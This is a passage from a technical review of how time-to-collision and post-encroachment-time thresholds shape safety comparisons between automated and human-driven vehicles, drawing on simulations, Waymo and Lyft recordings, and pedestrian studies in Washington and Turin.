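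Miqdady and colleagues simulated 20 km of motorway near Granada with vehicles at automation Levels 1 to 4. They used a threshold of 1.5 s if the follower was human-driven or at Level 1 or 2, where a person still has to intervene, and 0.75 s if it was at Level 3 or 4. Conflicts fell by 18.9% when 5% of the vehicles were at Level 3 and another 20% were at Levels 1 and 2, and by 94.1% when all were at Level 4. The lower threshold cannot explain much of the 18.9% reduction, because it applied to only 5% of the vehicles, but it could explain more of the 94.1% reduction, because it applied to all of them.

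They chose 0.75 s partly because it had given Morando and colleagues more consistent results than 1.0 s. At the Melbourne intersection, conflicts fell steadily as the share of automated vehicles rose when the threshold was 0.75 s, but with 1.0 s there were slightly fewer conflicts at a 75% share than at 100%. If this is the consistency they meant, the choice assumes that more automation should mean fewer conflicts, which is what the simulation is supposed to test.

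The choice of threshold also affects which vehicles seem to cause the danger. Miqdady and colleagues found that Level 3 and 4 vehicles were involved in conflicts 18% to 80% less often than expected from their share of traffic. Some of this difference comes from the thresholds, because a TTC of 1.2 s counted as a conflict when the following vehicle was human-driven but not when it was Level 4.

Simulations can also show a benefit when all vehicles have the same threshold. Miqdady and colleagues report that conflicts fell by 90% to 94% at full automation in a motorway simulation by Papadoulis and colleagues, which used a threshold of 1.5 s for all vehicles. In another motorway simulation with the same threshold, conflicts fell by 8.6%. The settings for the simulated driving can evidently affect the result as much as the threshold does.

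Tafidis and Pirdavani (2023) reviewed 17 simulation studies of highly automated vehicles, which used 11 different surrogate safety measures. They concluded that the measures were suitable for estimating relative safety, but sometimes failed to account for the vehicles' shorter headways and faster reactions and could therefore give false alarms. These false alarms are the main argument for a lower threshold. They also found that nobody had compared the measures with each other, and that the measures could not be validated against crash records. Without those records, a researcher can argue that 1.5 s is too high for automated vehicles, but cannot show whether 1.0, 0.75 or 0.5 s would be better.

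Another option is to keep the encounters that a lower threshold would exclude and grade them by severity. Sekadakis, Oikonomou and colleagues, in *Predicting Conflict Severity and Safety Impacts of Automated Vehicles*, simulated automated shuttles at five European sites. They classed a conflict as severe if TTC was 1 s or less, whichever vehicles were involved. After the shuttles were added, conflicts per vehicle-kilometre rose by 27% in Trikala, Greece, and fell by 5% on a campus in Linköping, Sweden. The odds that a conflict was severe were about 9% lower with the shuttles. A threshold of 1.0 s for the shuttles alone would have hidden some of the increase in Trikala.

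Some summaries don't give the TTC threshold. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025) reports about 25% fewer conflicts at full automation and attributes this to fast reactions. Without the threshold, a reader cannot tell whether the same vehicles would have had fewer conflicts at 1.5 s.

Andreotti and Selpi (2025), in *New microscopic indicators for evaluating traffic efficiency and safety*, use a continuous factor instead of a TTC cut-off. They multiply a score for smooth traffic by 1 − e^(−TTC) whenever a follower is faster than its leader. This factor is 0.78 at a TTC of 1.5 s and 0.63 at 1.0 s. The total still depends on the 1.5 s time gap and the other settings they gave the automated vehicles.

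### What the modeller decides in advance

A simulated vehicle keeps roughly the distance its modeller gave it, so the conflict count partly depends on the settings. In the Melbourne simulation, human drivers had desired speeds of 65 to 75 km/h and automated vehicles 69 to 71 km/h. On an open road, one automated vehicle would therefore catch up with another at no more than 2 km/h, and TTC would not fall below 1.5 s until they were about 0.8 m apart. For human drivers, whose speeds could differ by 10 km/h, that distance is up to 4.2 m. Computers probably do hold a steadier speed than people, but the simulation's results are not evidence of this because it was built into the settings.

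A lower threshold can also count a vehicle's quick reactions twice, because a vehicle that reacts quickly brakes sooner and so already has a higher minimum TTC than a slower-reacting vehicle in the same situation. The size of the reduction is also doubtful, since field studies have measured response times of about 1 to 2.6 s in ordinary following.

Oikonomou (2026), in *Multilevel crash risk assessment under autonomous vehicle integration*, reviewed 54 studies to find settings for automated vehicles and used the average values in a simulation of central Athens. This is more systematic than borrowing values from a single report, but the averages are still assumptions where the earlier studies assumed their values.

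Oikonomou also describes simulated traffic as "crash-free", because existing models are designed to avoid collisions. When simulated vehicles overlap, researchers generally treat it as a software error. Sekadakis and colleagues, for example, excluded every conflict with a TTC of 0.1 s or less. Excluding these conflicts is sensible if the software is at fault, but researchers can then learn almost nothing from the simulation about how near misses turn into crashes.

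Morando and colleagues did not model sensors failing to detect a car. They also left alcohol and fatigue out of their settings for human drivers, although they name these among the main reasons to expect automated vehicles to be safer. The simulation therefore cannot show whether the mistakes that automation would remove matter more than the ones it would introduce.

Including failures in a simulation can change the result. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) simulated vehicles that sometimes hand control back to a human driver near roadworks. As the share of these vehicles rose, single-vehicle conflicts fell, but conflicts between vehicles and total conflicts increased. How drivers took over affected conflicts between vehicles more than the share of automated vehicles did. In an earlier simulation of fully automated driving, conflicts approached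 zero as the share of automated vehicles neared 100%.

### Comparing designs instead of predicting crashes

Researchers can reply that these simulations, like SSAM, are meant to compare designs, and that nobody should read 412 conflicts as a forecast of crashes. Tafidis and Pirdavani judge the measures suitable for assessing relative safety, which supports this reply.

Morando and colleagues suggest that roundabouts may be preferable once all vehicles are automated, because full automation reduced conflicts more at the roundabout than at the intersection. With the first set of settings, the reduction was larger at the roundabout at both thresholds (62% against 52% at 0.75 s, and 29% against 20% at 1.0 s). With the second set, the reductions at 0.75 s were nearly equal (64% at the roundabout and 65% at the intersection). The two sites also had different traffic, and a larger percentage reduction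 at one site does not show that it would have fewer conflicts per vehicle.

Bello and colleagues ran matched simulations, which allow a stricter comparison because both runs in a pair have the same share of automated vehicles, type of human driver and thresholds.

The reply does not apply to comparisons of human traffic at 1.5 s with automated traffic at 0.75 s. Researchers could fix this with little extra work by running SSAM once at 1.5 s and then counting conflicts for all vehicles at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75 s. If the automated fleet had fewer conflicts at every threshold, the choice of threshold would not matter for that comparison. If the ranking changed with the threshold, they would need data from real vehicles on how low TTC can fall before an automated vehicle is in danger.

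## Waymo and Lyft vehicles at all-way-stop intersections

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used recordings released by Waymo and Lyft to study which vehicle goes first at a stop sign and how long the other then waits. Automated vehicles left long gaps when they went second, while human drivers left shorter gaps behind an automated vehicle than behind another human driver. The size of both differences depends on which encounters the analysis includes.

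### Finding encounters in the recordings

The Waymo data cover about 570 hours of driving in six US cities, and the Lyft data cover more than 1,000 hours of driving by a fleet of 20 cars in Palo Alto, California. Both consist of 20-second clips that give the position of every road user ten times a second. The automated vehicles' sensors recorded all of the data, including encounters between two human drivers nearby.

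Rahmani and colleagues wanted intersections where every approach has equal priority, so that the order in which vehicles cross depends on how the drivers negotiate. They searched the digital maps for stop signs and grouped signs that were all within 45 m of each other. They kept the groups that had at least three signs and a sign on every approach.

Two vehicles counted as a pair if they approached in different lanes, their PET was below 10 s and at least one of them changed speed by more than 3 m/s. The pair was merging if both left in the same lane and crossing otherwise. There were 1,424 merging and 1,185 crossing pairs. Rahmani and colleagues call all of them conflicts, but the conditions are loose. A driver who slows from 8 m/s to a stop meets the speed condition even if nobody else is near, and a PET of 9 s hardly indicates a near miss.

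### Who goes second

The table gives the averages for each company, manoeuvre and passing order. Required deceleration is the highest value the second vehicle reached before the first cleared the shared spot.

| Company and manoeuvre | Passing order | Pairs | PET | Minimum TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | Human after human | 283 | 4.08 s | 5.08 s | 0.53 m/s² |
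| | Human after automated | 149 | 3.83 s | 4.53 s | 0.69 m/s² |
| | Automated after human | 142 | 5.33 s | 5.37 s | 0.39 m/s² |
| Waymo, merging | Human after human | 107 | 3.97 s | 6.30 s | 0.58 m/s² |
| | Human after automated | 135 | 3.43 s | 5.05 s | 0.89 m/s² |
| | Automated after human | 48 | 4.73 s | 6.88 s | 0.38 m/s² |
| Lyft, crossing | Human after human | 456 | 4.68 s | 4.71 s | 0.61 m/s² |
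| | Human after automated | 62 | 3.85 s | 3.85 s | 0.88 m/s² |
| | Automated after human | 93 | 7.35 s | 4.81 s | 0.65 m/s² |
| Lyft, merging | Human after human | 793 | 4.62 s | 6.12 s | 0.59 m/s² |
| | Human after automated | 151 | 3.33 s | 5.27 s | 0.85 m/s² |
| | Automated after human | 190 | 7.08 s | 7.23 s | 0.54 m/s² |

In all four comparisons, PET was longest when the automated vehicle went second. It was 2.67 s longer than between two human drivers in Lyft crossings and 1.25 s longer in Waymo crossings. When a human driver followed an automated vehicle, PET was shorter than between two human drivers, although the 0.25 s difference in Waymo crossings was not statistically significant.

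Combining the two passing orders would hide this contrast. The average PET of all Lyft crossings that involve an automated vehicle is 5.95 s, compared with 4.68 s between human drivers. Automated vehicles would appear to make crossings safer by this measure if only that average were reported, even though the human driver left less room than usual in 62 cases.

The averages also show that a high PET threshold is poorly suited to stop signs. If every PET below 5 s counted as a conflict, the average PET between two human drivers would count as one in both datasets, even though the drivers were only taking turns, while the average PET for a Lyft vehicle going second would not.

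When the automated vehicle went second, minimum TTC was significantly higher than between human drivers only in Lyft merges. In Lyft crossings, average minimum TTC was nearly equal in the two cases, at 4.81 and 4.71 s, even though PET differed by 2.67 s.

The reason is that the formula for crossings, like the one in the EU rules, gives only the time until the second vehicle would reach the shared spot at its present speed. Suppose the second car is 12 m from the spot and travelling at 4 m/s. Its crossing TTC is 3 s whether the first car will clear the spot in one second or in three. If the second car then stops and waits, PET grows but minimum TTC stays at 3 s or less.

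Rahmani and colleagues write that they tracked TTC until the second vehicle passed the shared spot. Every minimum TTC would then be zero, because the vehicle's distance to the spot would shrink to zero. The average minimums of about 4 to 7 s suggest that tracking stopped earlier, probably when the first vehicle had cleared the spot. If so, the Lyft vehicles arrived on average at least 2.5 s later than their speed at the minimum implied, which means that they slowed down or waited after the minimum, too late to affect it.

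The merging formula divides the second vehicle's distance from the merging point by the difference in speed, so it leaves out how far ahead the first vehicle is. If the second vehicle is 10 m from the merging point and 2 m/s faster than the first, the formula gives 5 s. But if the first vehicle is already 10 m past that point, the vehicles are about 20 m apart and the usual TTC is about 10 s.

### Why the PET window matters

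The researchers first considered a PET limit of 5 s, taken from *Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2024). They raised it to 10 s because many merges in which the automated vehicle went second had a PET above 5 s. The lower limit would have excluded these merges, where the automated vehicle's caution lengthened the PET.

A 5 s PET limit would have excluded most of the Lyft crossings in which the automated vehicle went second. Their mean PET was 7.35 s with a standard deviation of 1.30 s, so at least three-quarters of the values were above 5 s whatever the shape of the distribution. If the values were roughly normally distributed, about 96% were above 5 s, compared with 44% for human pairs and 18% for human drivers following an automated vehicle. The limit would then have left about three of the 93 automated cases, the least cautious ones.

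An invented example shows what this does to a comparison. Suppose that five human drivers and five automated vehicles go second at the same intersection, with these PET values in seconds:

- human drivers: 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 4.5, 6.0
- automated vehicles: 3.0, 4.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5

| PET window | Mean, human | Mean, automated | Below 3.5 s, human | Below 3.5 s, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3.9 s | 6.0 s | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
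| 5 s | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

With the wider window, the automated vehicles' mean PET is 2.1 s longer, and they are half as likely to have a PET below 3.5 s. With the narrower window, the difference in mean PET shrinks to 0.4 s and the share below 3.5 s is the same for both groups. The narrower window keeps all the close encounters but removes most of the cautious ones they should be compared with. Reporting only the number of encounters inside the window would create the opposite bias, because the automated vehicles would seem to have hardly any.

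Li and colleagues reasonably chose 5 s because it was the highest of the critical PET values used in earlier studies, which ranged from 1.5 to 5 s, and they wanted to keep as many cases as possible. They also kept pairs whose centres came within 8 m of each other, so some longer waits remained. Their data came from automated test cars built by Argo AI. The largest average difference between an automated vehicle and a human driver going second was 0.9 s, for one type of left turn across oncoming traffic, much less than Lyft's 2.67 s. The Argo cars may have been less hesitant, or the filter may have removed their longest waits.

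The two sets of PET values are not directly comparable either. Argoverse-2 does not give vehicle lengths, so Li and colleagues measured PET from when the first vehicle's centre passed the shared spot to when the second's did. For two 4.7 m cars travelling at 6 m/s, this PET is about 0.8 s longer than one measured from when the first car's rear leaves the spot to when the second car's front reaches it.

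The 10 s window probably still excludes some cases. Both vehicles have to pass the shared spot within a 20-second clip, so if the first leaves it 13 s into the clip, any PET above 7 s cannot be recorded. The true average for Lyft vehicles going second may therefore be longer than 7.35 s.

### Does caution unsettle human drivers?

Rahmani and colleagues describe a paradox in which automated vehicles keep larger margins but may still create danger, because human drivers misread their caution or take advantage of it. Their main evidence is that required deceleration was higher when a human driver followed an automated vehicle than when one followed another human driver, for both companies and both manoeuvres. They suggest that drivers slow down late because they cannot tell whether the automated vehicle is yielding or about to go.

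This evidence is weaker than it looks. In this study, required deceleration and crossing TTC both depend only on the second vehicle's speed and its distance from the shared spot, and at any moment:

required deceleration = speed ÷ (2 × crossing TTC)

A car travelling at 6 m/s and 12 m from the spot has a crossing TTC of 2 s and a required deceleration of 1.5 m/s². At a given speed, a lower TTC means a higher required deceleration, so the two results for crossings are largely the same finding. The average required decelerations of 0.69 to 0.89 m/s² are also far below the 3 m/s² that the EU rules allow an automated vehicle to impose on another driver. The formula gives the braking that would stop the car at the spot, but the driver may not have needed to brake that hard.

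The number of close calls depends on the spread of PET values as well as their average, so a shorter average PET does not necessarily mean more close calls. In Lyft crossings, the standard deviation of PET was 2.18 s between human drivers and 1.28 s when a human followed an automated vehicle. If PET were normally distributed, about 7% of the human pairs would have a PET below 1.5 s, compared with 3% of the pairs with the automated vehicle first. For Lyft merges, the same calculation gives about 9% and 17%, so close calls would be more common with the automated vehicle first. PET values do not follow a normal distribution exactly, but Rahmani and colleagues could check these estimates by counting the encounters below 1.5 s.

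A slow first vehicle could also shorten PET without unsettling anyone. Suppose a human driver reaches the shared spot 9 s into a clip. PET is 4 s if the first vehicle left the spot at 5 s, but 3 s if a more hesitant vehicle left at 6 s, even though the human driver did the same thing. The wait at a stop sign also gives the driver time to roll forward and be ready to go.

Human drivers passed the spot faster after a Lyft vehicle had crossed than after another human had, averaging 6.40 m/s compared with 5.94 m/s. They passed more slowly after a Waymo vehicle than after another human, at 5.99 m/s compared with 6.53 m/s. Impatience could explain the first result and hesitation the second, but neither explains both.

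Rahmani and colleagues also looked for drivers who took the automated vehicle's turn. At each moment, they calculated which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft vehicle had more often been on course to arrive second, which the researchers attribute to drivers taking advantage of Lyft's caution. The same pattern appears if the Lyft vehicle simply gives way. For example, if the Lyft vehicle is 2.0 s from the point where their paths cross and the human driver is 2.5 s away, the human can arrive first without speeding up because the Lyft vehicle brakes early for the stop sign.

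Li and colleagues found that human drivers in the Argoverse-2 data who went second had similar PET values and braking whether or not the first vehicle was automated. None of the differences was statistically significant. The PET test excluded values of 4 s or more, but a dangerous reaction should show up among the shorter values. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers meet an automated vehicle too briefly at an intersection to learn its style and adapt.

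In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) tested three driving styles for an automated vehicle. Fifty drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets met the simulated vehicle at a four-way intersection with yield signs, and the vehicle matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version always yielded, one never did, and a third imitated human drivers and responded to the participant. The participant went first in 151 of 199 trials with the yielding version, 116 of 200 with the responsive one and 10 of 195 with the one that never yielded.

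Passing order therefore depends partly on driving style, which complicates any comparison that splits encounters by who went first. A cautious vehicle may go first mainly when the human driver has already stopped and is waiting for it, and that driver can then follow closely behind.

One simulator result does resemble confusion. In the layout where priority was unclear, the yielding vehicle sometimes went first after all. In the model that Broaddus and colleagues fitted to those trials, the participant accelerates early, brakes and waits, then accelerates again. However, there were only 13 such trials, and the researchers did not calculate TTC or PET, so it is unclear whether the false starts were dangerous.

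Away from intersections, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that human drivers cut in closer in front of Waymo vehicles than in front of other human drivers, with median gaps of 7.58 m and 9.57 m respectively. The paper suggests that drivers either exploit the Waymo vehicle's caution or correctly expect it to brake smoothly. Under either explanation, it is uncertain how dangerous the smaller gaps are. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo vehicle, the car cutting in was at least as fast as the Waymo, so TTC was infinite, and gaps below 5 m were rarer than in front of human drivers. The figures also contain either an error or an unexplained change of definition, because the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre (12.10 m) is larger than the median gap at its start.

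### Traffic behind the waiting vehicle

A PET of 7.35 s is safe for the two vehicles it describes, but it does not measure the risk to a third, such as the car waiting behind the automated vehicle. Suppose that car is 3 m behind, and its driver starts moving when the intersection clears, expecting the automated vehicle to go. If the driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the TTC falls to 1.5 s after 1.4 s. The automated vehicle may still be waiting then, and each additional second it waits raises the PET and makes the crossing look safer.

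Such an encounter could not appear in the results, because Rahmani and colleagues kept only pairs that approached in different lanes. They cite California crash reports in which unexpected behaviour by automated vehicles was a main factor, and earlier research that links such behaviour to rear-end collisions in particular. The recordings contain no crashes, so they cannot show whether long waits at stop signs are linked to those collisions.

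Long waits also hold up traffic. Li and colleagues estimated how many vehicles per hour could pass if the same encounter kept repeating. For the left turn mentioned above, the estimate was 675 vehicles per hour per lane when both drivers were human and 563 when the automated vehicle went second, a drop of 16.6%. The drop was only 3.5% when the automated vehicle went first. Delay may also affect safety indirectly, because a driver stuck behind a vehicle that is slow to go may accept a gap they would otherwise refuse. To detect this, researchers would have to measure TTC and PET for those drivers as well.

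### Recordings made by the automated vehicle

The automated vehicle was present in every clip, including those of two human drivers, so the human pairs do not represent traffic without automation. The vehicle's own position is always recorded, but its sensors can lose track of other cars when a van blocks the view or after the automated vehicle drives away. Recordings of human pairs with a long PET are therefore more likely to be cut short, which could make human drivers look less patient than they are.

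Position errors also differ between automated and human-driven vehicles. Li and colleagues compared the recorded speeds in the raw Argoverse-2 data with speeds calculated from the change in position, and found an average difference of 0.32 m/s for automated vehicles and 3.30 m/s for human-driven ones. Processing the data reduced these differences to 0.01 and 0.30 m/s. Li and colleagues also cite Jiao and others, who analyzed why human drivers seem to follow automated vehicles more closely and found that differences in traffic conditions and in how the leading vehicle drives could produce the same result without any change in the drivers.

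Rahmani and colleagues smoothed the speeds with a filter that keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. By its formula, a speed fluctuation that repeats every 4 s keeps almost its full size, one that repeats every 2 s keeps 71%, and one that repeats every second keeps only 6%. The filter removes sensor noise, but it also removes brief braking, which is much of the evidence of a late reaction. The smoothing affects PET less than TTC and required deceleration because PET does not use speed.

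Waymo had already smoothed its recordings, using both earlier and later frames to estimate each vehicle's position. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with video of driverless taxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. The dataset contained too few short headways and too little abrupt braking. When a traffic light turned green, the Phoenix taxis crossed the line about 2 s after the car ahead, sooner than any automated vehicle in the Waymo data. That comparison included only seven taxis.

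Smoothing may not be the only reason for the gap. The Waymo clips mostly show software from before 2021, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer software or different roads could explain part of it. For a study of thresholds, outdated software is as serious a problem as smoothing, because Waymo vehicles may no longer leave 5.33 s in crossings. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset, but they present the work as a method and draw no conclusions from the data because of its inaccuracies. All three also worked on the Phoenix comparison, so the two papers' warnings about the data are not independent.

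Differences between the cities explain only part of the gap between Lyft and Waymo vehicles. In crossings, pairs of human drivers had a PET 0.6 s longer in the Lyft data than in the Waymo data, so drivers or intersections in Palo Alto may differ from those elsewhere. But relative to the human drivers in each dataset, Lyft vehicles still waited 1.4 s longer than Waymo vehicles in crossings and 1.7 s longer in merges.

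Rahmani and colleagues also infer that human drivers forced Lyft vehicles to brake harder, because the Lyft vehicles' mean required deceleration in crossings was 0.65 m/s², compared with 0.39 m/s² for Waymo vehicles. But human drivers who went second in the Lyft data averaged 0.61 m/s², which was not significantly different from the Lyft vehicles' mean. The Lyft vehicles apparently approached much like the human drivers around them and then waited far longer, while the Waymo vehicles approached more gently and waited only a little longer. A single PET threshold for automated vehicles would not account for this difference.

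## Automated vehicles and pedestrians in Washington and Turin

At a crosswalk, a vehicle often waits for a pedestrian and then passes behind them, so PET depends on how soon it sets off again. Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, report that automated vehicles turning left in Washington, D.C. had a higher TTC near pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers did, but a lower PET. They also claim that thresholds set for human drivers misclassify some encounters because they don't account for how quickly automated vehicles respond or the rules they follow. In Turin, by contrast, researchers found that automated shuttles had a higher PET than human drivers because they waited far longer before passing behind a pedestrian.

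### Left turns at four intersections

Twelve cameras overlooking four intersections near George Washington University recorded every vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and scooter rider on a weekday afternoon. The data give their positions and speeds ten times a second. Elayan and Kontar found 28 identification numbers for automated vehicles, 14 spanning all four intersections and 14 only part of the route. Because the automated vehicles' route consisted of four consecutive left turns, Elayan and Kontar compared automated and human-driven vehicles only on left turns.

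The 28 numbers almost certainly belong to one car. *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM) Foggy Bottom Trajectories*, the official description of the data, describes a single test vehicle with Level 3 automation. Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar (2024) also list one automated vehicle for this site in *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM)*, the report on the project that collected the data. The numbers therefore seem to mark repeated passes by the same car, and the study compares many human drivers with one automated car on one afternoon.

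The project rented ordinary production cars because the pandemic had delayed the test vehicles it wanted to build. Talebpour and colleagues write that the driver of a Level 3 car remained responsible for safety and had to take over on request. A Level 3 driver normally does not have to supervise the system while it is on, so this arrangement sounds closer to Level 2. The driver, rather than the system, could have done some of the braking in the data.

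Elayan and Kontar used thresholds of 3 s for TTC and 5 s for PET for both automated and human-driven cars. The automated car had a higher TTC than human drivers, mainly with pedestrians ahead of it and to its left, where it was about to turn. Human drivers' TTC was more often close to 3 s, and when it fell below that, it stayed there longer. Human drivers also braked harder, often near the crosswalk, while the automated car slowed gradually along the turn. The automated car had lower PET values, and Elayan and Kontar concluded that it reacted earlier but left less room when it passed.

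### How TTC and PET can disagree

Suppose two cars turn left towards the same crosswalk at different times, and each has to cross a pedestrian's path. The first car slows early to 3 m/s, holds that speed and reaches the crossing point 1.5 s after the pedestrian has left it. Once the car is travelling at 3 m/s, it is not on course to hit the pedestrian, so its TTC is infinite. The second car approaches at 8 m/s and is 16 m from a pedestrian in its path when the driver brakes at 5 m/s². It stops, waits, and enters the crossing point 5.5 s after the pedestrian has left it.

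| Car | Minimum TTC | Conflict at 3 s? | PET | Conflict at 5 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows early and keeps rolling | infinite | no | 1.5 s | yes |
| Brakes late and waits | 2.0 s | yes | 5.5 s | no |

The first car has a low PET because it passed soon after the pedestrian, and the second has a low TTC because it approached too fast. Both measures are working as intended. The automated car in Washington braked early and gently, so it may well have driven like the first car.

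In the Washington study, however, Elayan and Kontar calculate TTC by dividing the straight-line distance between two road users by the speed at which they approach each other, without checking whether they would collide. When the pedestrian steps out of the first car's path, the car is 4.5 m away and still getting closer, so this formula gives a TTC of roughly 2 s instead of infinity. It would also give a low TTC for a car driving past someone waiting on the kerb. In this example, both measures would flag the first car, so part of the disagreement in Washington may come from how the study defines PET.

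### Closest approach within 5 m

Elayan and Kontar calculated PET as the difference between the times at which two road users reached the point where they came closest, rather than a shared spot. They did this for every pair that came within 5 m of each other.

Under this definition, a pedestrian and a car can have a PET even if their paths never cross. Suppose a pedestrian walks along the pavement, 3 m from the path of a turning car, and reaches the nearest point half a second after the car does. The PET is 0.5 s, although neither had to react to the other. How often this happens depends on how wide the pavements are and how many people use them, and the automated car repeatedly drove the same busy block.

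The study also uses the absolute time difference, so a car that passes 1.2 s behind a pedestrian gets the same value as one that cuts across 1.2 s in front. The first driver gave way, while the second may have taken the pedestrian's right of way. At the all-way stops in the Waymo and Lyft data, splitting encounters by passing order reversed the comparison with human drivers.

The meaning of the 5 m limit is also unclear. If it applies to the distance between the two road users at the same moment, it excludes a driver who stops 6 m short of a pedestrian and lets them walk away. The limit would then remove some of the most cautious encounters, as a narrow PET window does at stop signs. If it applies to the distance between their paths, it includes this driver but also more people who were only walking nearby.

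The choice of reference point on the vehicle affects PET most at low speed. The front bumper of a 4.7 m car reaches a given point about 1.2 s before the car's centre at 2 m/s, but only 0.4 s before it at 6 m/s. If the recorded positions mark the centre, the study overstates the PET of slow vehicles. This error would make a slow automated car look more cautious, so it cannot explain the car's low PET values.

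Comparing how many encounters each vehicle had with a PET below 5 s is less reliable than comparing the PET values. A single pass of the automated car could include four left turns, while a human driver who turned only once had fewer chances to meet a pedestrian. Elayan and Kontar also seem to have misread their graph. Because the automated car's cumulative curve rises steeply at the start, they infer that it had more such encounters. But the curve shows the share of vehicles with at most a given number of encounters, so a steep start normally means that most vehicles had few.

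### Where the misclassification claim comes from

In their literature review, Elayan and Kontar write that a short TTC may count as unsafe even when it is within an automated vehicle's operational limits, particularly at low speed and in predictable situations. They add that PET thresholds do not always reflect pedestrians' behavior or a vehicle's planned movements, which leads to misclassification. They cite three works for this, none of which includes a measurement of how often misclassification happens.

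One is the review by Tafidis and Pirdavani, which supports the argument about false alarms but contains no test of a threshold.

In *Real-Time Pedestrian Conflict Prediction Model at the Signal Cycle Level*, Zhang and Abdel-Aty (2022) used PET and TTC to identify pedestrian conflicts in traffic camera video, then trained computer models to predict these conflicts one signal cycle (about two to three minutes) ahead. Their best model found 73.9% of the conflicts in the test data. But because the labels came from TTC and PET, the model learned to reproduce those measures' classifications, including any mistakes. The abstract mentions automated vehicles only as part of a future system in which the model could adjust signal timing.

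Elayan and Kontar base the statement about PET on Xhoxhi and Wolff (2024), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Vulnerable Road User Safety*, who propose a score called the risk factor. An automated vehicle is assumed to know its own path for the next five seconds. For a pedestrian or cyclist, the method draws a cone that allows for changes of direction over the same period. It then works out when each of them could be in the area where path and cone overlap. The earliest moment at which both could be there is the risk time, which the following formula converts into a score between 0 and 1:

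risk factor = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.5 × (risk time − 2.5)))

The score is 0.90 for a risk time of 1 s, 0.68 for 2 s and 0.32 for 3 s. It accounts for the vehicle's plan and the pedestrian's freedom to turn, which is probably why Elayan and Kontar cite it. Xhoxhi and Wolff never calculate PET, so they do not test any PET threshold. Their score can also miss a close encounter that PET would detect. If a car could be in the shared area until 2.5 s from now and a cyclist could be there from 2.4 s, the risk factor is 0.54. If the cyclist could not get there until 2.6 s, the periods no longer overlap and the score drops to almost zero, although the predicted PET is only 0.1 s.

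Xhoxhi and Wolff also used human-driven cars in place of real automated vehicles. They took 589 minutes of drone recordings from four German intersections and treated some of the cars as automated, using the path each driver actually took as the computer's plan. They wanted to know whether vehicles would be safer if they shared what their sensors detect. The median risk factor fell from 0.61 when no vehicles shared this information to 0.34 when all of them did. They calculated the risk factor when a vehicle first detected a person, before any reaction, so the results cannot show whether a fast reaction makes a short TTC or PET safe.

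Elayan and Kontar do not test the claim. They apply the 3 s and 5 s thresholds to automated and human-driven vehicles alike and treat the automated car's low PET values as a possible safety concern, not as false alarms. They also use these thresholds to define safe driving in their main result. Only 1.63% of the recorded moments between the automated car and pedestrians or cyclists met all their conditions for safety, interaction and traffic flow. If the thresholds misclassify automated vehicles, that figure is affected too. Testing the claim would require an independent way to tell which encounters were dangerous. In their 2026 paper, discussed in a later section, they look for an alternative to fixed thresholds.

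### Planned close passing

The claim is plausible in at least one situation. Suppose an automated car approaches a crosswalk at 2 m/s and enters the shared spot 1.2 s after a pedestrian has left it. The PET of 1.2 s counts as a conflict under the 5 s threshold and most lower ones, but the car was 2.4 m away when the pedestrian left. With a reaction time of 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s², it would travel 0.7 m before braking and 0.33 m while braking. If the pedestrian had stumbled at the last moment and stayed in the way, the car could have stopped about 1.4 m short of the spot.

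The same PET leaves less of a margin at higher speeds:

| Speed | Distance when the pedestrian leaves | Stopping distance, reaction time 0.35 s | Stopping distance, reaction time 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.4 m | 1.0 m | 2.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.0 m | 3.8 m | 7.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 12.0 m | 11.8 m | 18.3 m |

At 2 m/s, a person who reacts in 1.0 s could also stop, but only barely, so the low speed alone makes this encounter a false alarm for either driver. At 5 m/s, the computer can stop in time and the person cannot, because the computer reacts faster. By this calculation, a PET of 1.2 s is enough to stop from up to 10.2 m/s (37 km/h) with the fast reaction, but only from up to 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) with the slow one.

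The 0.35 s delay comes from the UN rule for cut-ins on roads without pedestrians, so it is optimistic for a crosswalk. With the 0.95 s that the US project estimated for automated vehicles on freeways, the car travelling at 5 m/s would need 6.8 m and could not stop in time.

Even the creeping car cannot stop before the spot once it is within half a second of it. If a child ran back for a dropped toy then, the car could hit the child, although at no more than 7 km/h. A fleet that passes this closely thousands of times a day would occasionally meet such a child, so the encounter carries some risk.

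Cameras cannot show whether the car planned to pass so closely. A car that had failed to detect the pedestrian, and was creeping only because of the traffic ahead, could produce the same trajectory and PET. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need the car's record of when it detected the pedestrian and what movement it had planned, but the Washington data contain only actual movements. The car's early braking suggests that it had usually detected the pedestrian, but does not prove it for any particular encounter.

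### Hesitation and shared crosswalks

The stopping calculation does not account for the pedestrian, who does not know the car's reaction time. Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026), in *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, note that people often infer what an automated vehicle will do from how it moves. A car that rolls slowly towards a crosswalk may be ready to stop if necessary, but it looks much like a car that is about to go.

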